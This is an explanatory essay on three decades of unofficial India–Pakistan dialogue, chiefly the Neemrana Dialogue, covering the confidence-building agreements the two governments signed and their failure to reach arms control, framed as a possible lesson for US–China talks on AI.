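# Decades of unofficial India–Pakistan dialogue without arms control, and what it suggests for AI

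## What unofficial dialogue is, and three explanations of its record

Since 1991, retired diplomats, generals and scholars from India and Pakistan have met repeatedly to talk about nuclear weapons, Kashmir and how to keep a crisis from turning into a war. They hold no office and cannot sign agreements. In the same period, the two governments have signed a few measures that make an accidental war less likely, but they have not agreed to limit their nuclear weapons or missiles. Observers disagree about whether the meetings had anything to do with that outcome. Their disagreement has some bearing on artificial intelligence, because American and Chinese specialists now hold similar unofficial meetings about it.

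### Who is in the room

People in the field sort these contacts by who takes part and what authority they carry. Track I means official talks between governments, in which serving officials act on instructions. The halt in fighting of 10 May 2025 came from Track I talks, since the soldiers who arranged it spoke for their states. According to Daily Excelsior's *Pak DGMO Approached Indian Counterpart For Cessation Of Military Activities* (2025), India told its parliament that the two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) had settled it directly between them.

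Track II means unofficial talks between influential private people, often retired officials, who cannot commit their governments. The standard Indian–Pakistani case is the Neemrana Dialogue, which began in 1991.

Sometimes serving officials also attend in a private capacity, and the talks then count as Track 1.5. In practice the distinction is unclear. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, reported that serving officials had joined talks on crisis communication in Sri Lanka that June. Three days later India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that nobody had taken part officially, according to The Pioneer's *India has no role in India-Pak track 2 talks* (2026). Indian officials have also told a parliamentary panel that there is currently no Track 1.5 dialogue, while acknowledging that Track II continues, according to Kashmir Times' *No Normal Ties With Pak Until Terror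 Ends, Govt Tells Parliamentary Panel*. A government that has publicly refused to talk has a reason to prefer the less official label.

A back channel, by contrast, consists of secret talks between envoys whom leaders have authorised. The chief example is the talks on Kashmir from 2004 to 2007, the subject of Sinha's *The Kashmir Back Channel 2004–2007*, an interview with the scholar Happymon Jacob. According to The American, a magazine based in Rome, back-channel diplomacy brought the two countries close to a comprehensive peace agreement in 2007. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), notes that people often call Track 1.5 and Track II "back channel" diplomacy too. But a retired general in Track II talks lacks the authority to bargain that a leader's envoy has, so crediting Track II with the near-agreement of 2007 mistakes official work for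 unofficial work.

The political scientist Dalia Dassa Kaye, whose studies compare South Asia with the Middle East, reserves the term "Track II" for policy dialogues that aim to solve problems and whose participants have some access to official circles (*Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, 2005). She leaves out academic conferences and student exchanges. She admits that her definition comes close to what others call "track one and a half", and some of her participants are officials acting unofficially. She also borrows a distinction between "hard" Track II, which helps governments negotiate a particular deal, and "soft" Track II, which exchanges views and information. Regional security dialogues are mostly soft, and it would be odd to fault a soft dialogue merely for not producing a treaty.

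### Limiting weapons and lowering risks

An arms control agreement limits the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. A confidence-building measure (CBM) lowers the risk that one side will misread the other, without limiting the weapons themselves. For example, India and Pakistan notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but each may test as many as it likes. An arms control agreement might instead cap the number of tests or ban missiles above a certain range.

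CBMs of this sort can survive very bad relations. Daily Observer's *India-Pakistan maintain functional ties through DGMO talks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament which dealings still worked. He listed contact between the DGMOs, the missile-test warnings, and yearly exchanges of lists of nuclear installations and prisoners.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) require governments to give up less than arms control does, but they still meet resistance. Kaye's RAND study *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) describes a region-wide suspicion of CBMs as a foreign import, and intelligence services in both countries that dislike any measure requiring openness about military budgets or doctrine. Still, an army that gives a warning gives up some information rather than weapons, so a record with several CBMs and no arms control can be read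 in two ways. The dialogues may have got halfway to arms control, or the governments may have accepted only measures that required little of them, which they would have accepted without the dialogues.

### The conflict

India and Pakistan have both claimed Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947, and a military line, the Line of Control, divides it between them. An insurgency broke out on the Indian side at the end of the 1980s, and India blamed it on Pakistani support. By the spring of 1990, American officials feared a war that could turn nuclear. President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. *Non-Official Dialogue between India and Pakistan* (Shah 1997) reports that one of Gates's proposals was an unofficial dialogue that would let the two sides communicate even when official communication broke down.

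India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and within a year they fought at Kargil, on the Line of Control. The RAND study treats the period after the tests as a warning that nuclear weapons can make conventional fighting more likely. It also lists the lack of civilian control over Pakistan's military as one reason to worry about the arsenal's safety. The army has ruled Pakistan directly for more than thirty years in total and has kept strong influence over security policy the rest of the time, so negotiators can't be sure that a civilian prime minister's promise will bind the people who command the missiles.

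India wants an end to cross-border terrorism before anything else. Relations worsened in 2019, after a suicide bombing at Pulwama in Kashmir, an Indian air strike inside Pakistan, and India's decision that August to end Kashmir's special constitutional status. They worsened again in 2025, when gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam and the two countries fought for four days in May. Jaishankar repeated India's condition to parliament in August 2026 (Manhotra, *India-Pakistan Ties Can Move Ahead Only After End to Cross-Border Terror*, 2026). In November 2026 a Pakistani minister came to India, the first to do so in more than three years, but only for a multilateral event (Hindustan Times, *Address terror issue through joint forum, says Pakistan minister Malik*, 2026). That same week a figure in the ruling party (Outlook India, *No Dialogue With Pakistan As Long As Terror Continues*, 2026) and the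 leader of the opposition, Rahul Gandhi (webindia123, *Bilateral talks with Pakistan impossible until terror support ends*, 2026), both ruled out dialogue while terrorism continued. A change of government in New Delhi would therefore probably not remove the condition.

The two sides also disagree about the order of topics. Pakistan wants to discuss Kashmir first, while Kaye finds that India prefers to work through a broad agenda of confidence-building measures before it reaches Kashmir. Kaye also finds that India does not see arms control as a vital national interest.

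### Montville's case for Track II

The term "Track Two", meaning unofficial diplomacy, comes from Joseph Montville, an American diplomat. In *Healing History in the Family of Abraham*, Montville recalls attending a workshop on American–Soviet relations at the Esalen centre in California in the autumn of 1980. Washington had cut off cultural exchanges with Moscow after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments were barely talking. Montville used the term in a magazine article the next year. According to Peter Jones's book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he chose it simply to distinguish unofficial diplomacy from the official kind, which he called Track One. He was trying to persuade fellow diplomats, who mostly regarded unofficial efforts as irrelevant or a nuisance, to take them seriously.

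Montville argues that leaders in a conflict have to be strong and wary in the face of the enemy, or at least look it. Even exploring a compromise is dangerous for them because it looks like weakness. Private people run less of a risk. They can try out formulas away from the public and without bargaining for advantage, and leaders can pick up whatever looks promising. They can also influence public opinion at home so that it becomes "safer for political leaders to take risks for peace", a phrase that *Track Two Diplomacy* (Montville, 2006) repeats from his 1987 essay. Economic cooperation would then give both populations a stake in the result. He was explicit that none of this replaces official talks.

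The argument assumes that a leader wants to settle but is afraid to. Montville's 1981 definition explicitly relies on "best case analysis" and on an appeal to good will and reasonableness. If a leader does not want a settlement, or if an army gets funding and status from the conflict, Track II can do much less to help bring a settlement about.

Unofficial dialogue also involves a tension between talking in private and educating the public. Shah found this tension in the Neemrana Dialogue. Critics said that secrecy fed suspicion of a sell-out. Defenders answered that publicity would bring a backlash, and that privacy was one reason both governments let the meetings continue. Montville himself came to think that public opinion was the most neglected part of the idea.

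### Kaye's three stages

Kaye's account depends less on good will than Montville's does. She argues that people can keep disliking an adversary and still change their minds about whether cooperation would benefit them. She gives the example of the French, who cooperated with Germany after 1945 because they judged it to be in their interest, and whose feelings toward Germany warmed decades later. She then sets out three stages by which a dialogue might change policy.

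Kaye calls the opening stage socialization. Outside experts, usually Western, bring together a small group of influential people, including military officers, and teach them ideas from other regions, such as how the Americans and Soviets verified their agreements. The participants also learn what the other side fears, but some of the people Kaye interviewed came away thinking worse of their adversary than before.

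In the next step, filtering, participants adapt the imported ideas to local conditions and spread them beyond their own circle through the press, parliament, schools and civic groups. Kaye calls this step the weak link in practice.

In the last stage, transmission, the ideas change what governments do, including their military doctrine, budgets and perhaps an arms control regime. This requires a period of relatively low violence and what Kaye calls a "mentor", a serving policymaker who finds the idea useful and has the power to act on it. The movement of an idea from unofficial dialogue into government policy is more commonly called transfer, the term used in *Unofficial diplomacy*, a University of Ottawa profile of Jones, who runs his own India–Pakistan dialogue.

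South Asia has no regular procedure for passing ideas from unofficial dialogue to government, so transfer depends on personal connections. This makes it hard to choose participants, because people close to government tend to repeat its positions, while independent thinkers often have no contacts there. Shah is more pessimistic, writing that in both countries a few individuals at the top make strategic policy and even a former army chief is an outsider to it.

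In 2005 Kaye described the stages as largely sequential, but by 2007 she called them "not necessarily sequential". If an idea can go straight from the conference table to a ministry, then a missile-test warning, which few voters will notice, can become policy without any filtering. A cap on missiles seems unlikely to become policy that way, because the army would have to give something up and politicians would have to defend it. A failure to win over a wider public would therefore hurt arms control much more than it hurts CBMs.

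### Three explanations

According to the displacement explanation, unofficial dialogue took the place of formal talks or gave governments an excuse to avoid them. SFCG's *Track II Resources*, a reading list from the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, mentions the general concern that private groups can "pave the way for the inaction" of international political bodies. If this happened between India and Pakistan, there should be evidence that ministers pointed to the meetings when Washington or their own parliaments pressed them to negotiate, or that subjects dropped off the official agenda once Track II took them up.

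Timing alone would be weak evidence of displacement. A decade could have many unofficial meetings and few official ones because the breakdown of official talks led to the unofficial meetings, which is roughly Shah's account of 1990. Periods in which official and unofficial talks both flourished would count against displacement. So would governments disowning the unofficial meetings, because a government can't easily use a meeting it calls worthless as an excuse for avoiding official talks. India does disown them. Misri said in June 2026 that his government takes "no cognisance" of such events, and Hindustan Times' *Govt says Track-2 dialogues with Pakistan outside its purview* (2026) reports a similar answer from a junior minister that August. But these statements don't show what either foreign ministry was telling the Americans in the 1990s.

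The contact explanation is that unofficial dialogue maintained useful communication when formal talks had stopped. If so, we would expect the meetings to continue through the worst periods, participants to brief officials afterwards, and officials to learn things they could not easily have learned otherwise. Writing in 1997, Shah credits Neemrana with "filling the dialogue gap" and says that politics had delayed its meetings several times but had never ended them.

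This explanation depends on showing that the contact is useful. A dialogue whose members only recite official positions maintains contact but tells governments nothing they could not read in the newspapers. The explanation would also be weaker if meetings stopped when they were most needed, a danger the RAND study points out, or if other channels carried the same messages. Raksha Anirveda's July 2026 opinion piece, *Track dialogue India should avoid talks with Pakistan*, makes the last objection, arguing that India can already send firm messages through the DGMO hotline and through states friendly to both sides. Jaishankar's list of working contacts lends this objection some support. A defender has to name something a hotline cannot do, such as explaining at length what a piece of nuclear doctrine means, or floating a proposal that nobody has to take responsibility for.

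The political-obstacle explanation is that agreements failed because leaders and institutions did not want them, regardless of what the dialogues did. It predicts that finished proposals will go unsigned, that governments will accept measures that constrain their armed forces little and refuse others, and that progress will track changes of leader and lulls in violence more closely than the number or quality of meetings. The explanation becomes circular if an unsigned treaty counts as proof that nobody wanted it. Testing it therefore requires independent evidence of what leaders wanted, such as doctrine, budgets and statements they made beforehand.

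Hostility between India and Pakistan is not enough to show that interests blocked arms control. Kaye cites the Indian scholar Rajesh Basrur's point that a hard-headed view of the world did not stop the Americans and Soviets from controlling arms, so anyone offering this explanation has to identify which interest stood in the way, and whose it was. The explanation would be weakened if a leader had wanted a limit, had the army's consent, and lacked only a workable scheme, or if a dialogue had visibly changed a reluctant institution's position. A crude version of it is hard to square with the near-agreement of 2007, which came through official envoys but showed that some leaders evidently did want a settlement.

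The three explanations are mostly compatible. A dialogue might keep retired officers in touch through a bad decade while the army vetoed any limit on missiles and the foreign ministry cited the meetings whenever an American visitor asked what it was doing for peace. The mix could also differ from one decade to the next. The main conflict is between the strong forms of displacement and political obstacle. Strong displacement requires that governments would have held serious formal talks if the unofficial ones had not existed, which is false if leaders and armies were unwilling all along.

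## What the two governments signed and what they refused

India and Pakistan signed seven documents on military risk between 1988 and 2007, none of which limits nuclear weapons or missiles. One bans poison gas, but India later admitted to holding a large stock, which it destroyed under a worldwide treaty. The others mostly concern warnings, distances from the border and promises about accidents. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* counts four nuclear confidence-building measures in forty years and none after 2007.

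### The pledge not to attack nuclear sites

Both sides have kept the oldest of these agreements better than the others. On 31 December 1988, in Islamabad, the two foreign secretaries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reproduces the text, which has three articles. The first forbids any direct or indirect action aimed at damaging such a site. It defines these sites broadly, to include reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and any place that stores significant amounts of radioactive material. The second requires each government to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every 1 January. The third deals with ratification.

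The agreement took effect on 27 January 1991, and the governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities every year since 1 January 1992. The latest exchange reported here was on 1 January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). It was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) from News On AIR, India's state broadcaster. After the Pahalgam attack of April 2025, Pakistan claimed a right to suspend all its agreements with India. Both countries still respected this one during the fighting that May, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations*.

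Akhtar and Neog attribute the agreement's survival partly to how little it requires. It has no inspections, and since neither government has to publish its list, outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. The agreement also served both sides. Pakistan became anxious about its nuclear plants after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, while India worried about the F-16 aircraft that Pakistan was buying from the United States. Prime ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto then had the political will to sign. The Neemrana Dialogue did not yet exist, so it did not contribute to this agreement, the most durable one the two countries have.

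### Exercises, airspace and chemical weapons

On 6 April 1991, in New Delhi, the foreign secretaries signed two agreements meant to prevent a repeat of earlier war scares. One requires advance notice of large military exercises and troop movements, and keeps corps exercises at least 45 kilometres from the border and division exercises at least 25.

The other, the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, covers aircraft. Its text is in PA-X, a database of peace agreements. Fighters, bombers, armed helicopters and other combat aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the other country's airspace. Unarmed transport aircraft may fly as close as one kilometre. Each side must also give notice of air exercises near the border, even when it expects to respect those distances.

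These rules are the closest the two countries have come to limiting deployment, since they bar certain forces from strips of territory in peacetime. But they don't require either country to close bases or remove aircraft. The airspace agreement also makes an exception for eight named airfields, including Amritsar and Lahore, whose combat aircraft may fly to within 5 kilometres of the border.

It is harder to tell whether the armed forces observe the 1991 agreements than whether the governments exchange their nuclear lists. If an aircraft strays across the border, its own air force investigates and reports the result through diplomats. India's air strike inside Pakistan in February 2019 broke the airspace rules. The list of working contacts that Jaishankar gave parliament in August 2026 reportedly included missile-test warnings but no exercise notices, though this does not prove that the notices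 have stopped. *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024) recommends creating an unofficial body to monitor whether both sides keep their confidence-building measures, which suggests that nobody does this systematically now.

The chemical weapons declaration of 19 August 1992 goes much further on paper. In the text reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Agreement on Chemical Weapons* (1992), both governments undertake never to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical weapons, and repeat earlier statements that they possess none. A ban on a whole type of weapon is arms control by any ordinary definition. But if both statements had been true, neither side would have had to give up any weapons, and the text has no provision for checking them.

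India's statement proved hard to defend. India joined the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention, which does require declarations and inspections, and in 1997 it declared 1,044 tons of sulfur mustard, according to NTI's *India Chemical Overview*. NTI's summary of the bilateral agreement notes that this disclosure led to a dispute with Pakistan over whether India had honoured the declaration. India finished destroying the stock in 2009. Both countries remain bound by the Convention, which has made the 1992 text largely redundant. The one real case of disarmament between them therefore came through a multilateral treaty with inspectors, and it concerned a weapon that neither country's defence depended on.

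### Lahore and the agreements that followed it

Nine months after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India travelled to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. On 21 February 1999 their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum with eight undertakings, reproduced in Stimson Center's *Lahore Summit* (1999). They promised to:

- discuss their nuclear doctrines;
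- warn each other of ballistic missile tests;
- guard against nuclear accidents and report any that occurred;
- keep to their existing moratoriums on nuclear tests;
- agree on rules to prevent incidents at sea;
- review how well they were carrying out existing CBMs;
- improve their communication links;
- consult on disarmament questions in multilateral forums.

The promise on nuclear tests left each country free to resume testing. The moratoriums were unilateral, and under the memorandum either country could end its own without notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Neither country has announced a nuclear test since May 1998.

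The foreign secretaries gave their experts until the middle of 1999 to work out the details, but by then the two armies were fighting at Kargil. Commentators still cite the memorandum as a good example, according to The Diplomat's *Looking Back at the 1999 India-Pakistan Lahore Declaration* (2022), and it eventually led to two binding agreements. The governments never concluded the promised agreement on incidents at sea, and in October 2005 they settled for a communication link between their coast guards (High Commission of India in Islamabad's *Important Agreements*).

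The missile-test agreement dates from the same day, 3 October 2005. According to a minister's answer in the Parliament of India, officials had settled its text at talks in New Delhi on 5 and 6 August, where they also compared nuclear doctrines. Each side must give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day period in which it plans to test a ballistic missile. The distance rules, given in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), restrict only where a country tests its missiles. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, planned impact areas must be at least 70 kilometres away, and the missile's path may not cross either line.

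The agreement covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. Pakistan first tested a cruise missile on 11 August 2005, five days after that month's talks ended, and had no duty to warn India. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that India tested two air-defence missiles, which the agreement also leaves out, on the day of the signing.

The agreement renews automatically every five years unless one side objects, and the warning system was still working in August 2026. In March 2024 Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that India had given notice of a long-range missile test, but less than the required three days ahead. The agreement also requires yearly consultations on how it is working, but these appear to have lapsed, since the last round of official expert talks on nuclear measures was in December 2012.

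The second agreement, on nuclear accidents, dates from 21 February 2007. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, mainly requires each country to tell the other immediately about any accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread radiation across the border or start a nuclear war. Each country must also maintain its own safeguards, though it need improve them only "as it deems necessary", and must act in ways that the other is less likely to misread. The governments would send messages over the armies' DGMO hotline and a second hotline between the foreign secretaries.

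Unlike the missile agreement, this one lapses unless both sides agree to extend it. They extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, the second time until 2022 (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement*, 2017). It is unclear whether they have extended it since. Both agreements are narrow. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged it only two days later. Neither agreement clearly applied, because the missile was not ballistic and carried no nuclear warhead.

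### Pakistan's restraint regime and India's no-first-use offer

Pakistan proposed limits on weapons in October 1998, when the two countries' foreign secretaries met for the first time since the nuclear tests. It called its proposal a strategic restraint regime, and the proposal had three linked parts. The nuclear part would have kept ballistic missiles undeployed and banned missile defences. The conventional part called for a balance between the two countries' armed forces. The third part was a process for settling disputes, above all Kashmir.

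India objected to all three. It did not want to tie nuclear questions to Kashmir, and it saw no reason to give up its advantage in conventional forces, which it needed on two fronts. Its main objection to the nuclear part was that any ceiling it accepted in a deal with Pakistan would also limit it against China, which would not be a party to the deal. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon two years later, and the two countries still dispute their border. When Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton to explain India's tests of May 1998, he first cited the nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, and then Pakistan, which he said that neighbour had helped to acquire the bomb. Pakistani planners count all of India's forces as a threat, because India could turn missiles and divisions meant for China against Pakistan.

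China gives India a good reason to refuse a cap on warheads or long-range missiles, but a much weaker one to refuse limits on the shortest-range missiles. The first version of India's Prithvi flies about 150 kilometres and Pakistan's Nasr about 60, so these weapons matter mainly between the two countries. India could have given up such missiles without weakening its position against China much, but the two governments have not agreed to limit them either. Pakistan has its own reason to refuse, because it built Nasr to stop an Indian armoured attack.

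India proposed to Pakistan in 1994, and again after the 1998 tests, that both countries promise never to use nuclear weapons first. India has since adopted this rule for itself, and in 2003 it added an exception for responding to a chemical or biological attack. India's leaders have also used the offer to portray Pakistan as being at fault. Cervasio and colleagues quote India's president, K. R. Narayanan, who told Clinton in March 2000 that the danger in South Asia came from "those who refuse to make any such commitment".

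Pakistan refuses to promise not to use nuclear weapons first because its conventional forces are weaker than India's. It relies on the threat of first use to deter an Indian invasion, and giving up that threat would make a conventional war safer for India to start. Pakistan also could not verify India's own promise, and in August 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India's future policy would depend on circumstances. Pakistan has preferred a pact against war of any kind, which its military ruler Zia ul-Haq offered Indira Gandhi in the 1980s. Such a pact would rule out Indian retaliation for attacks by militants based in Pakistan, so India has had little reason to accept it.

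India's proposed no-first-use pledge would have restricted only when a country could use its weapons, so it would not have been arms control even if Pakistan had accepted it. Pakistan's proposal would have limited the weapons themselves, but it came in a package that India was almost certain to refuse.

Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, thinks the proposals failed for the same reason. Dalton (2016), in *What's the Future of CBMs in South Asia?*, argues that each side dismisses any measure that would weaken its own advantage in deterrence. He also suspects that neither government was entirely sincere in its offer. The terms support his argument, since each government asked the other to give up what it relied on most. The political-obstacle explanation holds only if an interest on each side stood in the way, and both interests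 are clear from the terms. India wanted to keep its freedom to arm against China and to answer terrorist attacks with conventional force, and Pakistan wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

Like Basrur, Dalton points out that such objections did not stop the Americans and Soviets. He also notes that India and Pakistan have struggled to make even simple additions to existing measures, such as extending the missile-test warnings to cruise missiles. A few days' notice of a cruise missile test would hardly change the military balance, so the conflict over deterrence explains the lack of arms control better than it explains the failure to improve the CBMs. The long gaps in official talks may be partly to blame for that failure.

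### When official talks stopped and restarted

For much of this period the main official talks were the Composite Dialogue, in which separate groups of officials worked on eight subjects. One group dealt with Kashmir and another with peace and security, including confidence-building measures. Discussing the subjects in parallel was a compromise in the dispute over whether Kashmir should come first. It also gave India more talks to cancel when relations broke down.

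Dalton (2013), in *Beyond Incrementalism*, describes a cycle in which a crisis makes both governments want to reduce tension and look responsible abroad, so they sign something. Attention then fades, the work slows, and another crisis undoes it. This fits the agreements of 1991, which followed the war scare of 1990, and the Lahore memorandum, which followed the nuclear tests. It fits the agreements of 2005 and 2007 less well, because they came during several years of fairly steady official talks. But steady talks did not guarantee progress. Dawn's *Pakistan and India agree to extend nuclear pacts* (2011) reported that the nuclear experts met in December 2011 after a four-year break. They met again a year later, and Dalton notes that neither meeting produced a new agreement.

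Attacks have sometimes interrupted the talks, but not always. India postponed talks for several months after the Mumbai train bombings of July 2006, whose victims were Indian. In February 2007 bombs killed 68 people, most of them Pakistanis, on a train running between the two countries. The foreign ministers met that week anyway, and the governments signed the nuclear accidents agreement (Arab News, *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal*). Whether an attack stops the talks depends partly on whom it kills and partly on how much the leaders want to continue.

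India has broken off talks mostly after attacks that it blamed on militants from Pakistan. Pakistan broke them off over Kashmir in 1994 and 2019. Neither government said in any of these cases that unofficial meetings had made official ones unnecessary. That counts somewhat against the displacement explanation, although a government using the meetings as an excuse would probably not admit it.

By late 2026 the two governments had very little diplomatic contact left. In June, Misri said that all channels to Pakistan were closed (Singh, 2026, *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected*). In October, Pakistan had only a chargé d'affaires in Delhi, who ranks below an ambassador (Jacob, 2026, *Pakistan envoy attends SCO luncheon ahead of Civilisational dialogue forum*). The Pakistani minister's visit in November included no formal talks with India (Hindustan Times, 2026, *India,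 Iran hold bilateral meet; no formal talks with Pakistan*).

| Date | What happened to official talks | Recorded cause or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | Foreign secretaries began a series of meetings | The war scare that spring |
| January 1994 | Pakistan ended the series after seven rounds | Deadlock over Kashmir and India's conduct there |
| March 1997 | Foreign secretaries met again, and in June agreed on eight subjects | Nawaz Sharif's election victory in Pakistan |
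| September 1997 | Talks stalled | Disagreement over how to handle Kashmir |
| September 1998 | Prime ministers agreed to restart talks | Foreign pressure after the nuclear tests |
| May 1999 | Talks stopped, three months after Lahore | The Kargil war |
| July 2001 | A summit at Agra ended without an agreed text | Disagreement over Kashmir and terrorism |
| December 2001 | India recalled its high commissioner and moved troops to the border | An attack on India's parliament |
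| January 2004 | Leaders agreed to resume the Composite Dialogue | A ceasefire, and a Pakistani assurance on terrorism |
| July 2006 | India postponed talks, which resumed that autumn | Bombs on Mumbai commuter trains |
| November 2008 | India suspended the Composite Dialogue | The attack on Mumbai by gunmen from Pakistan |
| February 2011 | Foreign secretaries agreed to resume full talks | A year of preparatory meetings |
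| January 2013 | India put talks on hold | The killing of Indian soldiers on the Line of Control |
| August 2014 | India cancelled a foreign secretaries' meeting | Pakistan's envoy met Kashmiri separatists |
| August 2015 | Pakistan called off a meeting of national security advisers | India objected to another meeting with separatists and wanted to discuss only terrorism |
| December 2015 | Foreign ministers announced a new Comprehensive Bilateral Dialogue | Meetings between the prime ministers and between their security advisers |
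| January 2016 | The governments put off the new dialogue, which never began | An attack on India's Pathankot air base |
| September 2018 | India cancelled a foreign ministers' meeting a day after agreeing to it | Killings of police in Kashmir, and Pakistani stamps honouring a militant |
| August 2019 | Pakistan expelled India's high commissioner and suspended trade | India ended Kashmir's special status |
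| April 2025 | India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty and cut diplomatic staff further | The Pahalgam attack |
| June 2026 | India said that all channels were closed | India's demand that Pakistan first end cross-border terrorism |
| November–December 2026 | A Pakistani minister visited Delhi, but official talks did not resume | A multilateral forum; India's condition on terrorism remained |

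## The Neemrana Dialogue, 1991 to 2018

In 1991, retired officials from India and Pakistan met at Neemrana, an old fort in the north Indian state of Rajasthan, to talk about the disputes between their countries. The group kept the name when it met elsewhere. *India-Pakistan Track II Peace making efforts*, published by CLAWS, a think tank close to the Indian army, calls it perhaps the oldest and best known of the unofficial dialogues. The two foreign ministries also took more notice of it than of most others. If unofficial talks changed official policy in the 1990s, the Neemrana dialogue is a likely place to find the evidence.

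### American sponsors

People were speaking publicly of war when Robert Gates visited the Indian and Pakistani capitals in May 1990, according to a Stimson Center study of the two countries' press (1998). Gates proposed an unofficial dialogue. A senior State Department official, cited by Shah, said that Washington had already been considering one since the last years of the Reagan administration, which ended in January 1989. The crisis seems to have given American officials a reason to go ahead.

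In 1990 the United States Information Service (USIS), which ran Washington's information and cultural programmes abroad, began organising discussions for Indian and Pakistani specialists on nuclear proliferation, confidence-building measures and regional economic cooperation. The discussions were named after WORLDNET, the American government's satellite television service. Shah traces both the WORLDNET discussions and Neemrana to seminars moderated in the region by Harold Saunders, a former assistant secretary of state who had worked on the Camp David negotiations between Egypt and Israel. The seminars followed the model of the Dartmouth Conference, which Saunders had helped to run, a series of meetings between prominent American and Soviet citizens that began at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1960.

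The Americans were a party to the conflict discussed at Dartmouth, the model for these talks, but in South Asia they were outsiders paying for talks between Indians and Pakistanis. Their government also wanted both countries to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. Shah found that many South Asians saw the funding as a way to force American non-proliferation terms on them. In February 1997 The Muslim, an Islamabad newspaper, printed a cartoon of Track II participants as rats following Uncle Sam down a deserted road.

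Accounts differ on the date of the first meeting. Dawn (2018) and Arab News give October 1991, while Firstpost's *Neemrana Dialogue* (2018) has only "1991-1992". Some later writing puts the start in 1990, probably because the USIS discussions began that year. October 1991 is the most precise of these dates, and it is consistent with Shah, who places the meeting in 1991.

The Neemrana dialogue did not produce the agreements on military exercises and airspace, which the foreign secretaries signed in April 1991, six months before the first meeting at the fort. India had offered Pakistan a package of CBMs in May 1990 that included notice of military exercises, a hotline between commanders and rules about airspace. The only measure signed between that first meeting and the 1998 nuclear tests was the chemical weapons declaration of August 1992, and Shah does not credit the dialogue with it.

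American foundations and German organisations later took over from USIS. According to The News, a Pakistani daily, the Ford Foundation paid for Neemrana in its early years, and an American once chaired it. T.C.A. Raghavan, a former Indian high commissioner in Islamabad, said in 2018 that third parties had funded most other Track II initiatives but that Neemrana "had more India-Pakistan character". He may have been thinking of the later rounds, since USIS and Ford were third parties. Shah concludes that unofficial dialogue in South Asia would not have happened without foreign initiative and money.

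A foreign sponsor may even have made the talks easier for Pakistan's foreign ministry to accept. In February 1995 the ministry called a convention of the Pakistan–India People's Forum "inappropriate" because of Indian conduct in Kashmir. The forum was a citizens' group that took no foreign money. A few days later the ministry was content to describe multinational talks in Goa as Track II diplomacy.

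### Why the organisers chose retired officials

USIS wanted people who could reach decision-makers quickly in a crisis. Retired diplomats and officers seemed the obvious choice because they had spent decades in government and still knew the people who ran it. Shah calls this the "old boys net" theory. The organisers also took a former official's willingness to attend as good evidence of real interest in better relations.

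Khaled Ahmed, a Pakistani journalist and former member, wrote that the organisers picked the teams carefully to represent the different views on each side. But these views did not differ much, and both teams upheld their national positions. Ahmed thought this was why the governments could regard the meetings as "a useful parallel process". If Ahmed was right, the foreign ministries accepted the group partly because it was unlikely to surprise them.

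By May 1995 the group had met eight times. Its members reportedly sorted the issues into four "baskets" (political, military, nuclear and economic) so that work on one could go ahead while another was stuck. This achieved little. The two teams split over whether Kashmir should come first, as their governments did.

The group's core members stayed the same, but it involved some other people. It brought together scientists, businesspeople, women and Kashmiri leaders from the two countries, and a north Indian chamber of commerce gave it a paper on the prospects for trade.

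### Shah's interviews

In 1997 Aqil Shah, then a young Pakistani researcher, studied the dialogue by interviewing Neemrana members, scholars, a former American diplomat and people from the foundations that paid for this kind of work. The interviews took place in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the United States. Shah doesn't say how many people he interviewed, and many spoke anonymously. He identifies none of them as a serving official of either government. The Ford Foundation also helped to pay for the study, but Shah still reported a good deal of criticism of the dialogue.

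Much of that criticism was about the retired officials. Some had designed and defended the policies that brought relations to such a low point, so they had a psychological stake in them. Critics also wondered why people who had not tried to change policy in office should discover the case for peace after retirement. The scholars Samina Yasmeen and Aabha Dixit, whom Shah quotes, observed that participants ended up taking positions very similar to their governments' when core issues came up. Others said that each team presented a united front and turned the dialogue into a "mini-government forum".

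Ahmed described how this happened. Participants would hide their personal opinions by claiming to be objective. They would state the collective view, then warn that a proposal "won't go" in the political climate at home. Nobody had to order them to do this. Shah added that people tend to close ranks in front of an adversary, especially if they think their side is weaker.

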